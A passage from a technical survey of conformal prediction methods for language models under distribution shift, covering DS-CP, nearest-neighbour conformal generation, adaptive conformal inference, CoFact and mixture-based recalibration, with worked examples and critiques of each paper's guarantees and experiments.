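Lin and colleagues apply reweighting to embeddings in Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction (DS-CP). The user needs labelled source prompts and a batch of unlabelled target prompts, and proceeds as follows:

1. Compute the embedding of every source and target prompt.
2. Train a classifier to predict the domain from the embedding, and convert its output into an estimated density ratio ŵᵢ for each calibration prompt.
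3. Set λ to the largest of these ratios.
4. Divide each ratio by the sum of all n ratios plus λ. Assign the resulting shares to the calibration scores, and assign λ's share to a score of infinity.
5. Take the first score at which the running total of shares reaches 1 − α. Use this threshold for every prompt in the target domain.

Step 3 is the main departure from ordinary weighted conformal prediction, which assigns the new prompt's own ratio to infinity and therefore gives different prompts different thresholds. In the nine-score example, the largest calibration ratio is 2, and the shares add up like this:

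| Score | Density ratio | Running total with λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 to 0.30 (five scores) | 0.5 each | 0.24 |
| 0.40 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.43 |
| 0.60 | 2 | 0.62 |
| 0.90 | 2 | 0.81 |
| infinite | λ = 2 | 1.00 |

With α = 0.2, the threshold is 0.90 for every prompt. The prompt with a ratio of 4, which had an infinite threshold before, now gets three of its four options.

Lin and colleagues explain to general readers that the method gives more influence to past examples that resemble the new setting. It compares each example with the target batch as a whole. If the hospital's doctors ask about both hearts and bones, calibration questions on both topics get high weights and help set the threshold for a question about a broken wrist.

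The substitution prevents a new prompt with an extreme ratio from forcing an infinite threshold. In the earlier example, where ten of 1,000 source prompts had most of the calibration weight, a typical target prompt had an infinite threshold. With DS-CP, λ is 1 and the calibration ratios add up to about 11, so only 8% of the weight lies at infinity and the threshold for 90% coverage is finite. But the ten heavy prompts almost entirely determine that threshold, which cannot be lower than the highest of their scores and will usually equal it.

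DS-CP can still produce an infinite threshold. For a 90% target, the threshold is finite only if the calibration ratios add up to at least nine times the largest one. In the nine-score example, the ratios add up to 8.5 and the largest is 2, so the sum is below the required 18. With α = 0.1, every target prompt would therefore get every option.

However, with this substitution, DS-CP loses the guarantee that ordinary weighting gives when the density ratios are exact. Suppose half of the target prompts are about a new disease that accounts for 1% of source prompts. With 50 calibration prompts, there is a 61% chance that none is about the disease. In that case, all 50 have the same ratio of about 0.5, λ is 0.5 as well, and DS-CP returns the unweighted threshold. If that threshold covers 90% of other prompts and 40% of those about the disease, coverage in the target domain is 65%.

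With ordinary weighting, each question about the disease would have a ratio of 50 and an infinite threshold, which would at least warn the user that the calibration data contain almost nothing about the question. DS-CP instead returns an answer set of normal size, without this warning.

### What the coverage theorems guarantee

Write πᵢ for the share of calibration score i in step 4 and πₙ₊₁ for λ's share. Let S be the list of all n + 1 scores, including the unknown score of the new prompt's correct answer, and let Sⁱ be the same list after that score has changed places with the i-th calibration score. Theorem 4.1 of Lin and colleagues then states that, if λ is at least as large as every estimated ratio,

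coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σᵢ E[πᵢ · TV(Sⁱ, S | G)].

TV is the total variation distance, E is an average over possible data, and G stands for the estimated ratios and λ. The formula resembles the bound of Barber and colleagues, but it allows the weights to depend on the prompts, whereas theirs required the user to fix the weights in advance. The swapping argument requires λ to be at least as large as every ratio. Otherwise, a swap could produce a threshold above the one the user applies, and the proof would no longer limit the number of misses.

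Two further theorems replace the distance between whole lists with simpler quantities. Theorem 4.2 assumes that each score depends only on its own prompt's embedding Zᵢ and that the scores are independent once the embeddings are known. The loss of coverage is then at most

2 Σᵢ E[πᵢ · TV(Sᵢ | Zᵢ, Sₙ₊₁ | Zₙ₊₁)],

which compares the distributions of one calibration score and the new score, each given its embedding. Theorem 4.3 also assumes that prompts with the same embedding have the same distribution of scores in both domains, and that moving a distance d between embeddings changes this distribution by at most L × d. Together the three theorems give

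coverage ≥ 1 − α − 2L Σᵢ E[πᵢ · d(Zᵢ, Zₙ₊₁)].

Coverage is therefore close to the target if the highly weighted calibration prompts have embeddings near that of the new prompt and scores differ little between nearby embeddings.

A user can measure the distances between embeddings, but can't measure L, the rate at which scores can change in the target domain, without target labels. L can apparently be very large, since accuracy on the edited mathematics problems dropped sharply even though their embeddings barely moved. Assuming equal score distributions means assuming covariate shift after embedding, which can fail if the mix of prompts that share an embedding changes. Where only the correct answers differ, as at the two hospitals with identical questions, DS-CP becomes standard conformal prediction.

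Lin and colleagues say in the abstract that the method preserves validity, which normally means coverage of at least 1 − α. The theorems prove this only when the distances are zero, as with exchangeable data. Otherwise, the guaranteed coverage is lower by an unknown amount, which Lin and colleagues acknowledge can be large if scores change sharply between domains. Theorem 4.1 shows what coverage depends on, but users can't calculate a guaranteed coverage level from it.

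The bound can also be far below the actual coverage. In the easy/hard example with 1,000 calibration prompts, exact ratios of 0.25 and 4, and an embedding that separates the two groups, DS-CP's coverage is close to 90% because λ has only 0.4% of the weight. But Theorem 4.1 compares each calibration score with that of a random target prompt. At the source threshold, coverage is 20 points above the target average of 75% for easy prompts and 5 points below it for hard ones. Easy prompts have 20% of the weight and hard ones 80%, so the distances average at least 8 points and the theorem guarantees at most 82%. Ordinary weighting with the same exact ratios guarantees 90%.

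In the other direction, Theorem 4.4 limits how cautious the method can be. If no two scores are equal,

coverage < 1 − α + E[πₙ₊₁] + Σᵢ E[πᵢ · TV(Sⁱ, S | G)].

The new term is λ's average share, and the user can compute this share for their own data. Proposition 4.5 relates it to the effective sample size n_eff:

1/(n_eff + 1) ≤ πₙ₊₁ ≤ 1/(√n_eff + 1).

In the nine-score example, the effective sample size is 6.4, so the share must be between 13% and 28%, and it is 19%. A large share indicates that few source prompts resemble the target batch. A small share is less informative, as with the new disease, where it was only 2%.

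### Tests on 272 pairs of subjects

Lin and colleagues tested DS-CP on a processed version of MMLU with 17 subjects and six options per question instead of the usual four. They calibrated on one subject and tested on another, for all 272 ordered pairs. They used 16 open models from earlier generations, such as Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral-7B, with 1 − p as the score and a coverage target of 90%. The embeddings came from all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which scored 50.6% on the number test, and the domain classifier consisted of 50 small decision trees. Because the models' output probabilities were already public, all the experiments ran on a laptop.

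With standard conformal prediction, every model had coverage well below the 90% target on some pairs of subjects, and several models were below it on more than half of the pairs. DS-CP raised every model's median coverage and substantially reduced the number of pairs with low coverage, though some stayed below the target. Lin and colleagues describe the resulting increase in set size as modest and report similar results with the cumulative score used in adaptive prediction sets.

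To find out whether DS-CP merely makes all answer sets larger, Lin and colleagues compared it with standard conformal prediction pair by pair. Coverage rose most where standard conformal prediction had fallen furthest below the target, and changed little where coverage was already sufficient. This is consistent with successful adaptation, but a higher threshold for all pairs could produce a similar pattern, because a pair with 98% coverage can gain at most two points while a pair with 75% can gain up to 25.

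The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations because its only baseline was standard conformal prediction. One useful addition would be standard conformal prediction with a stricter target, chosen so that its answer sets have the same average size as DS-CP's. Another would be DS-CP with its weights randomly shuffled among the calibration prompts, which would keep the caution from λ but remove any information from the embeddings. The experiment also did not compare DS-CP with ordinary weighting or with the method of Joshi and colleagues, which was also tested on MMLU.

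The tests of λ suggest that some of the improvement comes simply from a more conservative threshold. Lin and colleagues multiplied the default λ by 0, 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2 and 5. Larger values never lowered coverage but led to larger answer sets. Coverage could fall short on pairs with a large shift when λ was below the default, so the weights alone were not always enough. Raising λ above the default hardly improved coverage and quickly enlarged the sets. In the nine-score example with α = 0.2, any multiplier from 0 to 1 gives a threshold of 0.90, and a multiplier of 2 makes it infinite.

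Lin and colleagues tried three embedding models (MiniLM, MPNet and E5) and three classifiers (decision trees, a small neural network and logistic regression), and the distributions of coverage and set size largely overlapped, so a user can probably start with a standard choice. But agreement between embedding models doesn't show that they keep the right information, because they can share the same weaknesses. In Deng and colleagues' number test, an MPNet model also scored close to chance, at 51.5% on the original questions.

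All of these results come from exam questions whose official answers don't depend on which subject the calibration questions came from. The experiments therefore test covariate shift, and don't show what happens when the correct answer to a question changes in a new domain. Lin and colleagues also note that the method needs enough target prompts to estimate the shift, that a stream of new prompts would require new theory, and that free text would require different scores. They add that larger answer sets aren't evidence that the model itself has become more reliable.

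### Nearest neighbours in text generation

Text embeddings can miss what makes a prompt difficult for a language model. An alternative is to use a language model's hidden states, the vectors it computes internally as it processes a text. Torti and colleagues compared the two methods for finding neighbours when choosing between models for prompts from unseen benchmarks. Replacing text embeddings with hidden states from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct raised the score, defined as answer quality minus a penalty for cost, from 0.662 to 0.701 on RouterBench and from 0.753 to 0.773 on SPROUT. Always using the best single model scored 0.662 on RouterBench and 0.758 on SPROUT. These tests did not measure coverage.

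Ulmer, Zerva and Martins (2024), in *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Language Generation with Nearest Neighbors*, had already used hidden states for conformal prediction. Their method builds a set of possible next tokens at every step of a text:

1. Run the model on calibration texts. At each position, give it the correct text so far and store its hidden state, together with the nonconformity score of the correct next token.
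2. While generating a new text, find the 100 stored hidden states closest to the current one, z.
3. Give the neighbour with hidden state zₖ the weight exp(−‖z − zₖ‖² / τ), which is 1 at distance zero and falls towards 0 as the distance grows. The number τ controls how quickly it falls.
4. Compute a weighted threshold from the 100 scores, with a weight of 1 at infinity.
5. Draw the next token from those that the threshold admits.

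Each token thus gets its own threshold, and unlike DS-CP, the method warns of unfamiliar text by including the whole vocabulary in the set. Suppose the target is 90%. If all 100 neighbours have a weight of 0.5, infinity has 2% of the total weight and the threshold is finite. If the neighbours are so far away that each has a weight of 0.05, infinity has 17% and the threshold is infinite. Because the warning depends on distance, the method cannot detect that a nearby example has a different correct continuation.

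Ulmer and colleagues tested translation models and models that continue a text. They calibrated the latter on 10,000 sentences from Wikipedia and tested them on 1,000 from other web pages. With a 90% target, the results were:

| Task | Parameters | Coverage | Average share of vocabulary in the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | 400 million | 83.3% | 17% |
| German to English | 1.2 billion | 88.7% | 25% |
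| Japanese to English | 400 million | 84.7% | 18% |
| Japanese to English | 1.2 billion | 89.0% | 30% |
| Continuing web text | 350 million | 94.3% | 17% |
| Continuing web text | 1.3 billion | 95.4% | 20% |

An earlier conformal method, which groups calibration tokens by how uncertain the model is, covered over 99% of tokens, but its prediction sets contained 88% to 99% of the vocabulary. The nearest-neighbour sets were much smaller but still averaged more than ten thousand tokens in the translation tests.

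Coverage also seems sensitive to the settings. In a separate comparison of targets and neighbourhood sizes, again with 100 neighbours and a 90% target, the smaller translation model reached 94.4% coverage on German and 74.5% on Japanese. Ulmer and colleagues chose τ by searching for the value that brought coverage on calibration data closest to the target. A user without labels from a new domain cannot check whether that value suits it.

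To simulate a shift, the researchers added increasing amounts of random noise to the models' internal vectors. The nearest-neighbour sets grew and coverage stayed close to the target. The earlier conformal method returned almost the entire vocabulary, while nucleus sampling, a common way of limiting the choice of next token, lost coverage when continuing web text. But the noise left the texts and their correct next tokens unchanged, so the experiment, like Doula and Mühlhäuser's temperature experiments, disturbed the model without testing it on a new domain.

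The method doesn't guarantee 90% coverage. Ulmer and colleagues rely on a bound from Barber and colleagues, but they acknowledge that weights computed from the data don't meet the bound's assumptions.

Even if coverage were correct for individual tokens, it could be much lower for whole answers. If each token set contained the correct token 90% of the time and misses were independent, every token in a 20-token sentence would be covered only about 12% of the time. The researchers also measured coverage by giving the model the correct text before each token, which is impossible when it writes a new answer.

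## When the mix of prompts is unknown or keeps changing

DS-CP estimates the difference between two domains once, from a batch of target prompts. The estimate is useful only while later prompts resemble that batch. *CoFact* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives search queries about Covid-19 as an example of a changing mix, since their frequency rose and fell sharply during the pandemic.

Suppose a user collects the batch in a month when the mix of easy and hard prompts matches the source domain. All density ratios are then 1, so the threshold doesn't change. If the share of hard prompts later rises to 80%, coverage still falls from 90% to 75%. Pooling a year of prompts doesn't fix this, because ratios for the average mix give answer sets that are too large in easy months and too small in hard ones.

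### Correcting the threshold after each miss

If correct answers arrive soon after each prompt, the user can adjust the threshold without estimating any ratios. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace the fixed miscoverage level α with a level αₜ that changes after every round t:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

Here errₜ is 1 if the answer set missed the correct answer and 0 otherwise, and γ is a small step size. The next threshold uses αₜ₊₁ in place of α. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers the level by 0.0045, which makes the next sets larger. A hit raises the level by 0.0005, so it takes nine hits to cancel one miss.

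The level cannot drift far below 0, where the answer set contains every option and cannot miss, or far above 1, where the set is empty and always misses. Adding up the updates over T rounds shows that the average error rate differs from α by at most about 1/(γT). With γ = 0.005, the bound is 10 percentage points after 2,000 rounds and 1 point after 20,000. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this a weaker guarantee than the usual one because it holds only on average over the stream. But it holds under any shift, including conditional shift.

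Adaptive conformal inference (ACI) cannot run without errₜ, which records whether the answer set missed the correct answer. For the question about the legal age for buying alcohol, the set {18} contains the correct answer in Britain but not in the United States, so the level should rise in Britain and fall in the United States. Without a label, the user doesn't know which update to make.

*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of labels needed but still requires some. In each round, its method either returns an answer set or collects the correct answer, never both. Over T rounds, it collects labels in a randomly chosen share of about T^(−1/3), and uses each label to calculate how every possible threshold would have performed. Expected coverage falls below the chosen level by at most an amount proportional to T^(−1/3). A stream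 of 1,000 prompts needs about 100 labels, and a stream of a million needs about 10,000. Rounds used to collect labels count as misses.

### Tracking density ratios in a stream of prompts

CoFact needs no labels from the stream. It combines claim filtering with density ratios that it re-estimates after every prompt:

1. Start with n source prompts, the model's responses, and a label for every claim in them. Compute each response's nonconformity score as in ordinary claim filtering.
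2. In round t, take one new target prompt, have the language model respond, and split the response into claims. Nobody labels these claims.
3. Represent each prompt and its response by a feature vector φ(z), and estimate the density ratio as r̂ₜ(z) = exp(−φ(z)·θₜ), where θₜ is a list of learned coefficients.
4. Compute θₜ as a weighted average of the coefficients from a pool of estimators with lifetimes of 1, 2, 4, 8 and more rounds.
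5. Use these ratios to compute the new prompt's threshold, as in ordinary reweighting.
6. Delete every claim whose confidence score is below the threshold, and return the rest.
7. Update all the estimators and their weights with the new prompt, and go on to the next round.

The estimators learn by reducing a loss that depends only on which prompts are old and which is new. For the logistic model that Hu and colleagues use, it works out as

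average of log(1 + r(z)) over the calibration prompts + log(1 + 1/r(zₜ)),

where zₜ is the new prompt with its response. The first term is small if source prompts have low ratios, and the second is small if the new prompt has a high one. This is the loss of an ordinary domain classifier, except that each round supplies only one target prompt.

One prompt is weak evidence about the current mix, so an estimator must combine it with earlier prompts. A longer memory makes the estimate less sensitive to chance but slower to adapt when topics change. Nobody knows in advance how fast the topics will change, so CoFact runs several memory lengths in parallel, a scheme that Hu and colleagues adapted from *Adapting to Continuous Covariate Shift via Online Density Ratio Estimation* (2023).

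With 2,000 rounds, the pool contains about a dozen estimators, and those with a better record get more weight in its average. Each estimator takes smaller steps as it accumulates data. When its lifetime ends, it restarts from the pool's current average and takes large steps again. If the topics change abruptly at round 1,000, the estimator with a 64-round lifetime restarts at round 1,024 and can move quickly towards the new mix.

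### What CoFact guarantees

CoFact assumes that the probability of each claim being correct, given the prompt and response, never changes. This is less plausible for a long stream than for a single batch, because more of the correct answers will have changed by the end, and CoFact would still use the old labels. The number of EU member states, for example, has changed over time.

The density ratio must also stay below a fixed limit, which rules out topics absent from the source domain, such as Covid-19 if the calibration prompts date from 2018. Two further assumptions are that the formula in step 3 can represent the true ratio exactly in every round, and that the estimated ratios don't shrink to almost zero across the source domain.

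Under these assumptions, Hu and colleagues bound the gap between α and the average error rate over T rounds. Let V be the total change in the prompt distribution, which is the sum of the changes from each round to the next, each measured as twice the total variation distance. Apart from constants and logarithms, their theorem states that with high probability the gap is at most

max{(V/T)^(2/3), T^(−1/2)} + n^(−1/2).

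However, the proof only establishes an exponent of 1/3 for V/T. If the mix changes abruptly 40 times in 2,000 rounds, with a total variation distance of 0.25 each time, then V is 20 and V/T is 0.01. The first term is then 4.6 percentage points with the stated exponent and 21.5 with the proven one. With either exponent, the gap shrinks to zero if n and T grow and the average change per round becomes small.

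The guarantee also covers only the average over the whole period, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge. An error rate of 5% in the first half and 15% in the second meets a 10% limit, but people who use the system only in the second half still face the 15% rate.

### Tests on simulated and real topic changes

Hu and colleagues tested CoFact on three datasets, with the aim that at most 10% of filtered responses should contain a false claim. Language models produced the factuality labels for all three:

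- For MedLFQA, a set of medical questions, GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote the responses. It also judged each claim against a reference answer by a person or another model.
- For WikiData, GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote short biographies, and a model checked each claim against passages from Wikipedia.
- WildChat+, a new dataset, contains 1,450 prompts from real conversations with ChatGPT. GPT-4o-mini selected prompts that Wikipedia could answer, and the labels came from a similar check against Wikipedia.

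The measured error rates therefore depend on the judging models, and experts might disagree with those models' judgements. In one example, the filter deletes "open-source" from a description of the code editor Visual Studio Code. Hu and colleagues count this as a success, although the editor's source code is open and only Microsoft's packaged version has a proprietary licence.

The first two datasets have no natural drift, so the researchers created it by changing how they sampled test prompts. On MedLFQA the mix moved towards longer responses, and on WikiData towards people whose Wikipedia pages get fewer views. Over 2,000 rounds, the mix changed steadily, followed a wave, or switched back and forth at regular or random intervals. The baselines were standard claim filtering and a conditional version that aims to control errors within groups of prompts. The ranges cover all four patterns:

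| Dataset | Method | Responses with a false claim | Claims kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedLFQA | Standard filtering | 17.2–19.2% | 91% |
| MedLFQA | Conditional filtering | 5.1–6.3% | 36–40% |
| MedLFQA | CoFact | 10.0–10.6% | 71–72% |
| WikiData | Standard filtering | 11.6–12.5% | 78% |
| WikiData | Conditional filtering | 27.4–28.4% | 91% |
| WikiData | CoFact | 10.3–10.5% | 75% |

CoFact came close to the 10% limit in every test, but the simulated shifts suited it. The labels stayed fixed, so the covariate shift assumption held by design. The sampling formula was also exponential, like CoFact's model of the density ratio.

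It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from tracking the changes. Hu and colleagues also estimated the ratios just once, from all the test prompts together. On MedLFQA, this single estimate gave error rates of 14.5% to 15.2% under the changing mixes. When they held the shifted mix constant, which left nothing to track, its error rate was still 14.1%, compared with 9.6% for CoFact. Most of CoFact's advantage on MedLFQA therefore probably comes from how it estimates the ratios, or from greater caution, since it also kept fewer claims (71% against 86%). On WikiData, the single estimate had error rates of 10.5% to 11.3% under the changing mixes and kept slightly more claims than CoFact. A user could not have made this estimate in advance, because it uses future prompts. When the ratios were estimated from only the first 500 prompts, the error rates were higher on both datasets.

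In another comparison, ACI received the true labels after every round. With a step size of 0.01 and a steady change on MedLFQA, Hu and colleagues report that ACI had an error rate of 1.4% and kept only 13% of claims. These figures don't fit the update rule if the test ran for 2,000 rounds like the others. An error rate of 1.4% would have raised αₜ by 0.01 × 2,000 × (0.10 − 0.014) = 1.72, from 0.1 to 1.82. Since αₜ can rise by at most 0.001 per round, it would have been above 1 for at least 820 rounds. The filter deletes nothing when αₜ is above 1, so it should have kept at least 41% of claims. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about ACI.

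The topics in WildChat+ changed naturally. Hu and colleagues calibrated on the earlier half of the prompts and tested on the later half. They show the results as curves, without overall error rates. CoFact's error rate was above the limit in the first 50 rounds, when it had seen few target prompts, and came close to the limit after round 150. Standard filtering stayed above the limit, and conditional filtering kept more claims but made many more errors. Each point on a curve covers about 100 consecutive responses, so in a single run it has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. Without labels, a user couldn't tell when the early period of excess errors had ended.

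### Mixtures of known domains

The problem is easier if the labelled prompts come from several known domains and only their shares change. With K domains, the target distribution is

λ₁P₁ + … + λ_K P_K,

where P_k is the distribution of domain k and λ_k is its unknown share. The user has to estimate K shares instead of a density ratio for every possible prompt.

*Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* calibrates on such mixtures. Let m_k(q) be the number of the n_k calibration scores from domain k that are at most q. The threshold is the smallest q for which

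λ̂₁ m₁(q)/(n₁+1) + … + λ̂_K m_K(q)/(n_K+1) ≥ 1 − α.

Suppose there are 99 easy and 99 hard calibration prompts, and 80% of target prompts are hard. The source threshold from the easy/hard example admits 95 easy and 70 hard scores, so the sum is only 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.70 = 0.75. A higher threshold that admits 98 easy and 88 hard scores raises the sum to 0.2 × 0.98 + 0.8 × 0.88 = 0.90.

The estimated shares come from a classifier that predicts a prompt's domain. One version of the method uses the classifier's probabilities for each prompt to set that prompt's threshold. Another averages the probabilities over a batch and sets a single threshold. The paper proves that the second version achieves the coverage target if the average is correct for every possible mix, and describes this condition as easy to satisfy.

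However, one possible mix consists only of hard prompts. The classifier's average output is correct for that mix only if the classifier is certain that every prompt is hard, so the condition requires a perfect classifier. If the classifier instead gives the correct domain a probability of 0.9 on average, and 80% of target prompts are hard, its average output is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% hard, and the threshold is too low.

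In image tests with 26 domains, both versions stayed close to a 95% target across 100 mixes, while standard calibration fell short on some. The only test with a language model used a third version, which needs no domain labels. For each new prompt, it keeps the calibration prompts with the most similar embeddings and gives the closest ones the highest weights.

In this test, Llama-3-8B answered trivia questions and school mathematics problems, and GPT-4o judged the answers. The researchers had 819 prompts of each kind before selecting false answers for calibration. They aimed to flag a chosen share of false answers under 100 random mixes of the two kinds. Their method's recall, the share of false answers it flagged, was steadier, but the paper shows this only in a plot. Trivia and mathematics are also unusually easy to tell apart, and recall doesn't measure how many correct answers the method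 flagged by mistake.

### Models trained on one domain after another

Training can itself make some domains harder than others. In continual domain pretraining, developers train a language model on one domain after another, and it may forget parts of the earlier ones. Zhou and Cheng (2026), in *Robust Uncertainty Quantification for Self-Evolving Large Language Models via Continual Domain Pretraining*, calibrate the final model for a target set that mixes these domains in unknown proportions:

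1. Set aside two groups of questions from each domain, one to locate the domain and one with labels for calibration.
2. Average the embeddings of the first group to get a centre for each domain.
3. Assign every calibration and target question to the domain with the nearest centre.
4. Measure how often calibration questions from each domain end up in each of the others, and use these rates to correct the target counts.
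5. Weight the calibration scores by the estimated share of their domain, or resample the calibration questions in those proportions, and compute the threshold.

Step 4 removes the bias in the earlier example. If 10% of the questions in each of two domains go to the wrong one, and 74% of target questions go to the hard domain, the true share b of hard questions must satisfy

0.9b + 0.1(1 − b) = 0.74, so b = 0.8.

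This is the same calculation as for the share of flu patients under label shift. It becomes unstable when domains overlap. An error of 1 percentage point in the assigned share becomes an error of 1.25 points in b when 10% of the assignments are wrong, and 5 points when 40% are wrong.

For their main test, Zhou and Cheng divided trivia questions into five domains using keywords such as "planet" and "river". They fine-tuned three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and used 1,000 calibration questions per domain. In two of the test sets, one domain supplied 3,000 questions and each of the others supplied 200 to 500. Without correction, coverage was too high when geography dominated and too low when entertainment dominated. Geography was relatively easy because the models had been trained on it most recently. Both reweighting and resampling brought coverage close to targets between 75%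 and 95%, though the results appear only in plots.

The estimated domain counts were fairly accurate. When entertainment dominated, its estimated count was off by 1% on average, and the counts for the other four domains were off by 4% to 10%. The larger errors do little harm because those domains are small. A 10% error on 300 questions is 30 questions, in a test set of about 4,000. But on MMLU, the error for individual subject groups reached 35%.

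The 2025 preprint by Zhou and Cheng gives average set sizes for Llama-3.1-8B with reweighting. These results include their rejection procedure, which declines some questions and can add "can't answer" to a set:

| Coverage target | Mostly geography | Mostly entertainment |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.75 | 2.10 |
| 90% | 2.54 | 3.72 |
| 95% | 4.29 | 10.49 |

Raising the target from 90% to 95% nearly tripled the average set size in the harder mix. The scores shifted little between domains on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, so that dataset was a weaker test of the reweighting.

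Neither paper on mixtures tested a mix that changes over time, but a user could re-estimate a few shares often. With 200 prompts from one week and 10% of them assigned to the wrong group, the standard error for a share of 50% is about 4.4 percentage points. In the easy/hard example, an error of this size would change coverage at the source threshold by about one percentage point.

### Domains missing from the calibration set

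Mixture methods have no category for a domain that is missing from the calibration set. Suppose the labelled questions cover cardiology and dermatology, and doctors start asking about a tropical disease. The classifier must divide its probability between the two known domains, and one of the two centres is always nearest. If most of the new questions go to dermatology, the estimated share of dermatology rises and every question gets a finite threshold. Suppose that threshold covers 90% of the familiar questions and 60% of the new ones, which make up 30% of the total. Coverage is then

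0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 60% = 81%.

The version based on embedding similarity gives little warning either. With the settings from its image tests and 1,638 calibration prompts, it would keep the 164 most similar prompts. Even if all 164 had a cosine similarity of zero to the new prompt, infinity would get only 2.5% of the weight, so the threshold for 90% coverage would be finite. CoFact limits the size of its features and coefficients, which puts a fixed upper limit on its estimated ratios. With enough calibration prompts, it therefore also gives a completely new topic a finite threshold.

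The questions within a known domain can also change. If geography questions shift from capitals to small villages, the domain's share may stay the same while the model makes many more mistakes. Both papers on mixtures assume this doesn't happen, and neither tested a target domain that was absent from calibration. A user can look for prompts far from every centre without needing labels, but the edited mathematics problems show that harder questions can have almost the same embeddings as familiar ones.

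## Replacing missing labels with model predictions

Methods that compare prompts can miss an increase in difficulty, as they would with the edited mathematics problems. The model's own output may be a better guide to difficulty. If a model is much less confident on target prompts than on source prompts, it is probably also wrong more often. Some methods use the model's answers as pseudo-labels. Others keep the source labels and use the model's confidence to adjust the threshold.

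### Treating the top answer as correct

The simplest approach is to run split conformal prediction on target prompts and take the model's most probable answer to each one as its label. Suppose α = 0.2 and the model gives these probabilities on nine target prompts:

| Prompt | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top answer | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
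| Correct answer | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.06 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

The model is overconfident. Its average confidence is 89%, but it answers only six of the nine prompts correctly. With the score 1 − p, where p is an answer's probability, the eighth smallest score is 0.20 for the model's top answers and 0.94 for the correct ones. Using the top answers as pseudo-labels therefore sets the probability cut-off at 0.80 instead of 0.06, and the answer sets contain the correct answer for six prompts instead of eight.

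Pseudo-labels of this kind cannot make the threshold too high, because the top answer has the lowest score of any candidate. In *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026) study a score based on the gap between a candidate and its strongest alternative. With that score, any finite threshold gives sets of at most one answer, so coverage cannot exceed the model's accuracy. For an 80% target, the sets average about 0.8 answers on both easy and hard prompts.

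Drawing each pseudo-label at random from the model's probabilities for the options would give the scores the right distribution if those probabilities were accurate, but they often aren't accurate enough. In *Adapting Conformal Prediction to Distribution Shifts Without Labels*, Kasa, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested a similar shortcut on images, adding classes to the set until their probabilities summed to 90%. The sets contained the correct class for 88% of new photographs of familiar objects, but only 48% of microscope images of cells.

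Wrong predictions do less harm under label shift, because the user can measure the model's error rates for each class on labeled source data, as in the flu example. *PAC Prediction Sets Under Label Shift* (Si, Park and colleagues, 2023) combines these rates with the predictions on target data to compute a confidence interval for each class's weight. The intervals allow for estimation error, so the prediction sets keep a guarantee that holds with high probability.

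### Adjusting the threshold to the model's confidence

Yilmaz and Heckel (2022), in *Test-time recalibration of conformal predictors under distribution shift based on unlabeled examples*, keep the source labels and change only the miscoverage level. They look for a level β such that calibrating on the source domain with β gives coverage of 1 − α in the target domain:

1. Record the model's confidence, meaning the probability of its top answer, on every source and target prompt.
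2. Find the value q_T that a share α of the target confidences lie below.
3. Find the value q_S that a share 1 − α of the source confidences lie below.
4. Compute β = min{share of source confidences below q_T, share of target confidences at or above q_S}.
5. Set the threshold with the source labels, using β in place of α.

Suppose α = 0.1. If 10% of target prompts have confidence below 0.40 but 4% of source prompts do, the first share is 0.04. If 10% of source prompts have confidence of at least 0.95 but 6% of target prompts do, the other share is 0.06. The method then sets β to 0.04 and calibrates for 96% coverage on the source domain.

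This works if the scores of correct answers shift along with the model's confidence. Yilmaz and Heckel prove that, with enough data, a version using only q_T reaches the target in a simple setting with two classes and two features. One feature always indicates the correct class, and the other does so less reliably in the target domain. In this setting, the classifier makes mistakes only when the features conflict, and a conflict also lowers its confidence.

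No such link exists in the hospital example, where the confidences are identical and β equals α at both hospitals. If a model becomes more confident in a new domain without becoming more accurate, β can exceed α, and the answer sets shrink when they should grow.

With the score 1 − p, standard calibration with a 90% target covered only 38% of sketches of familiar objects. Yilmaz and Heckel report that their confidence-based method almost closed such gaps on several image datasets. On infographics, density-ratio weighting did better than their method when the labelled calibration data included infographics, but slightly worse when the data contained only real images.

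All of these tests used image classifiers. The method would run unchanged on multiple-choice questions, but a good result on images is weak evidence of how closely a language model's confidence follows its accuracy on a new subject.

### Scaling probabilities by entropy

Kasa and colleagues use entropy, which takes into account the probabilities of all the options:

h(x) = −Σ p log p.

Entropy is 0 when one option has all the probability and largest when all options are equally probable. The method computes u, the (1 − α) quantile of the entropies on target prompts, and multiplies every probability by max(1, u) before applying the source cut-off. A more conservative version multiplies by the square of this factor.

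Suppose the source cut-off is 0.40 and u = 1.25. Multiplying the probabilities by u has the same effect as lowering the cut-off to 0.32, and multiplying them by u² has the same effect as lowering it to 0.256. If a question's options have probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, one option meets the cut-off with u and two meet it with u².

No theorem connects this factor to coverage. Kasa and colleagues used target labels to work out what the factor should have been on each dataset. A power of u between 1 and 2 was about right for mild and moderate shifts, while severe ones needed a higher power.

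The factor also depends on the number of options. With natural logarithms, entropy cannot exceed 0.69 for two options, 1.39 for four and 6.91 for a thousand. The method therefore has no effect when there are two options. With four, even the squared factor cannot lower a cut-off of 0.40 below 0.21.

A further version also updates the classifier on the unlabelled target images, using small training steps that reduce its entropy. This can make the classifier more accurate, but it also reduces u, even if the classifier has only become more confident in wrong answers. With the squared factor and a 90% target, coverage and average set size were:

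| Images | Source threshold | Entropy scaling | Entropy scaling and updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| New photographs of familiar objects | 81%, 2.5 | 91%, 7.6 | 91%, 8.7 |
| Artwork | 50%, 3.4 | 72%, 23.3 | 80%, 16.1 |
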